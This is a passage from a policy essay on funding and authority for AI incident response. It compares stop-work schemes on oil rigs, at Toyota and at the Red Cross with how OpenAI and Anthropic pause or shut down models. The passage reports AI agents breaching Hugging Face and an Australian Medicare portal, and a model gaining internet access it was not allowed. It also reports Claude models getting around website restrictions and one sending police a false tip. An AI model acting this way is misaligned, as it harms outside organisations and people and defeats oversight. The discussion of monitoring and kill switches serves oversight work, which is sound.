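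The damage would also spread well beyond the developers. According to Trout and colleagues, leading AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large American companies since ChatGPT launched. Many potential buyers of AI bonds therefore already have a lot to lose from an AI disaster. Reti and Weil suggest that these buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, which would add to the cost.

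Disputes about the cause of an incident could delay payment under every design except a fund that pays before the cause is settled. The drug company Merck claimed roughly $1.4 billion for losses from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, but its insurers argued that the policies excluded acts of war. They settled in January 2024. CSIS concludes that any AI scheme should define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. This is good advice for compensation, but a response fund needs a looser test, because investigators may have to spend money to discover the cause.

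In practice, the government would bear any losses too large for the whole industry to cover, whatever the law said. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop that would pay once the industry's own money ran out, but to wait for better data on losses before putting it into effect. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is developing. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay and will cost nothing. But a promise of public money can make companies less careful even if nobody ever claims it. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American backstop for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, has had this effect.

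A modest levy collected in advance seems the best way to fund the response, with compensation funded by payments after the event. Officials could spend the levy immediately and then bill the responsible company, as they do after an oil spill. Bonds could add to the fund, but the response should not depend on them until someone has tested their triggers in a real incident or a demanding exercise.

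The fund should probably also pay for temporary replacements when officials shut down a model that hospitals or water companies rely on. The FRONTIER Act gives the commerce secretary no reason to choose a narrower order when one would be enough, but paying for the replacements from the secretary's own emergency budget would give the secretary one. The secretary might then hesitate to order a necessary shutdown when the fund was nearly empty, so the power to issue the order should not depend on the balance.

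## Standing powers and set-aside money inside companies and aid organisations

A company can switch off its own AI model without an emergency declaration, a judge's approval or an export rule, and it will often know about a problem before any official does. Whether it acts early depends on what it has already decided about who may act and how much they may spend.

### What organisations arrange in advance

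Many organisations put one named person, the *incident commander*, in charge of each emergency. American fire services developed the system after the California wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies struggled to work together. The first qualified person on the scene takes command and keeps it until someone else formally takes over. Software companies now use a similar system when a service fails.

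*Stop-work authority* lets any worker, however junior, halt a dangerous task. It is a form of pre-delegation, but a fairly safe one, because a mistaken stop usually only delays work, whereas the nuclear commanders of the 1960s had permission to do something irreversible.

A spending limit approved in advance lets the commander hire help immediately and explain the cost later. Organisations also sign contracts with outside responders before an incident so that help is available when they need it. American law requires tanker owners and many oil facilities to secure private crews and equipment for a worst-case spill, by contract or similar means.

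### Stopping work on an oil rig

Offshore drilling has one of the clearest stop-work schemes because American regulators wrote it into their safety rules in 2013. Anyone on a rig may stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental damage, and the company may not punish them for it. Anyone told to stop must do so at once. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the rig decides the danger has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing.

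The regulators had good reason to protect people from reprisals. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon already had stop-work authority in 2010. The well was behind schedule and over budget, and federal investigators later listed the crew's failure to stop after several warnings as a contributing cause of the blowout.

Toyota reduces this reluctance by making stops ordinary. An assembly worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, a team leader comes over, and the line halts if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. Workers pull the cord so often that doing it takes no bravery, but a power meant only for catastrophes is used too rarely to become routine in this way.

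### The Red Cross emergency fund

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies has run its Disaster Response Emergency Fund since 1985. A national society applies after a disaster, or shortly before one that forecasters expect, and the federation can release money in about a day. Grants for small and medium disasters usually come to a few hundred thousand Swiss francs. For large disasters, the fund can instead lend money, which the society repays from the public appeal that follows, helping to refill the fund.

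Since 2023 the federation has also insured the fund. Once grants for natural disasters pass 33 million francs in a year, insurers provide up to 20 million more. This is risk layering, but without a parametric trigger, because the federation's own spending decisions determine when the cover starts.

Some evidence suggests that paying out this quickly helps people. In 2017 the Red Cross gave cash to about 1,000 households in Bangladesh just before a flood peaked. Gros and colleagues compared them with similar households that got nothing and found that the recipients ate better and took on less high-interest debt. The cash came from a separate German-funded scheme, so the result supports early payment in general more than it supports this fund.

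### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

AI developers had time to prepare before the events of 2026. *Deployment corrections* (2023) proposed contingency plans for models that turn out to be dangerous after release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives the final decision on releasing a model to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or designee appoints its members for one-year terms and may decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision. If a severe risk develops suddenly, the group's chair is supposed to arrange an immediate response with the chief executive or designee.

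This is clearer about who may release a model than about who may stop one in an emergency. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties, describes an incident response plan and teams that investigate and contain incidents. It does not name any person or post with the power to pause training or withdraw a model, or mention money reserved for a response. The response plan itself may be more specific.

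OpenAI became more precise after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because the teams stop when they are unsure, as workers do on Toyota's assembly line.

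In November OpenAI added a central off switch for research, called Control Room. Each job must keep checking that it still has permission to use a model. A researcher or a monitoring system can withdraw that permission, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If Control Room fails, every job loses access. Raj (2026) adds in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down released models.

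The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system gives the instruction. If an alert takes its full 30 minutes and the teams take their full 30 minutes to respond, about an hour passes between the first warning sign and the stop, which is a long time for an agent that works at machine speed. The published descriptions also leave unclear whether a researcher may stop a colleague's job, and what happens to someone who halts an expensive training run by mistake. Experience on oil rigs suggests that how such mistakes are treated matters a great deal.

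### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

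The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but every leading developer can say the same about its rivals. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Companies always had that freedom, and it creates no commitment that outsiders could enforce.

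Anthropic has some internal checks. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and receives regular briefings. The trust can also ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, but none of these powers lets it order a pause. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy under rules that forbid retaliation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several pauses that summer but does not identify who ordered them or who could have overruled that person. It describes automatic stops more clearly: when a model in a test tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human. This is much quicker than paging people first, though it will presumably end some harmless tasks.

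In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no public information on how Google DeepMind would report a serious incident. The company has said it would "aim to share" information with governments if a model posed a material and unmitigated risk to public safety.

### Reserved people and computing power

OpenAI's two frameworks set aside no money for incidents, and Anthropic's account of its summer pauses mentions none. Companies this size have a harder time finding skilled engineers and computing power at short notice than finding cash, so cash is probably not their main constraint.

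In April 2026 Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

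Moving staff this way works if the leadership agrees, but it takes them from other work, much as officials took money from elsewhere to respond to Zika. The move also came before that summer's incidents, when there was time to plan. Even so, the effort missed the tests that outside companies ran on Anthropic's models, where several of the incidents took place.

OpenAI has instead accepted a permanent increase in its use of computing power, estimating that monitoring adds about 20 percent to what the monitored work uses. But in April 2025 it gave safety drills a lower priority and shifted its attention to continuous testing of its safeguards, which does not show whether the people on call know what to do when a safeguard fails.

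The Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 20 September, a model in training still gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The new barriers had failed within weeks of OpenAI describing them, so the company still needed the power to halt this work.

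Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of slowing down to meet those standards. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee had the authority to make this decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its next product was only briefly delayed.

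On 9 October, Anthropic took its broadest measure and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had found Claude models doing things on real websites that nobody had asked for, usually by working around a restriction. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the cut-off will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. This condition is loose, and Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has met it. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases when the company tested them, but they may do worse against behaviour it has not seen.

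### Slow to notice, slow to tell

Anthropic acted quickly once it looked for problems. It began reviewing records of its cyber tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, according to its report a week later. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. But the earliest incident dated from April, and the company started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

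The Philadelphia police had a similar experience. On 18 July a Claude model sent them a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a public web form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. The police had marked the tip as spam and never acted on it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic published its findings 11 days after the discovery, so most of the delay was in detecting the tip.

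Australia waited at least as long. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI needed better monitoring if it was unaware of the breach for most of that time, or a rule about whom to notify if it knew.

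Part of Anthropic's problem, by its own account, was that it watched only some high-risk tests as they ran and, for most, checked a sample of the records afterwards. A company that checks 5 percent of its records and always recognises misbehaviour has a 5 percent chance of catching something that happened once. If the same thing happened in 20 separate runs, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Sampling therefore finds repeated misbehaviour fairly well but usually misses single events, which can be serious.

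### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The law also protects whistleblowers.

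New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

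These laws would have done little to shorten the delays in Philadelphia and Australia. California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, so it does not help companies notice incidents sooner. The state's definition of a critical incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a false tip that hurt nobody would probably not count. The reports go to state officials, not necessarily to the people affected.

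Federal guidance comes closer. In October 2026 three American agencies, including CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they include running drills, reporting near misses, notifying anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, and sharing timelines and transcripts with that party's responders. At little cost to developers, a state could make notification a legal duty with a short deadline and ask each company to name the post with authority to order a pause.

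### Will a company stop when it costs money?

A company may not use a power that loses it customers, though the 2026 record gives some reassurance. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused great cost and delay to its research. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision it said was independent of any incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Dario Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission at many points. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not.

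But nearly all these measures affected research, new features or models not yet on sale. The closest thing to a test with a released product was the dispute over Fable in June, when, by David Sacks's account, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic had a good argument that the danger was small, so the refusal doesn't prove that it would keep selling a model it believed to be dangerous. We have little evidence of what a leading developer would do if it had to take its main source of income offline for a month.

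Competition makes this harder. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that OpenAI has cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. The argument serves OpenAI's interests, but developers do face this pressure.

Still, nobody outside the company can act as fast. An official cannot see an internal test go wrong, and even a well-drafted emergency order takes hours to issue. The company should therefore have the first chance to stop a system, and officials should be able to issue an emergency order if the company refuses.

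Restarting a system is seldom as urgent as stopping it. Under the federal practices, companies should check that their strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it, and write down the risk they are accepting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run. But the federal practices leave the final decision to the company's leaders, who have the most to gain from restarting. A board committee or an outside auditor could approve the restart instead, perhaps delaying it by a few days. Junior staff might then be more willing to stop a system, knowing that their bosses could not quietly switch it back on.
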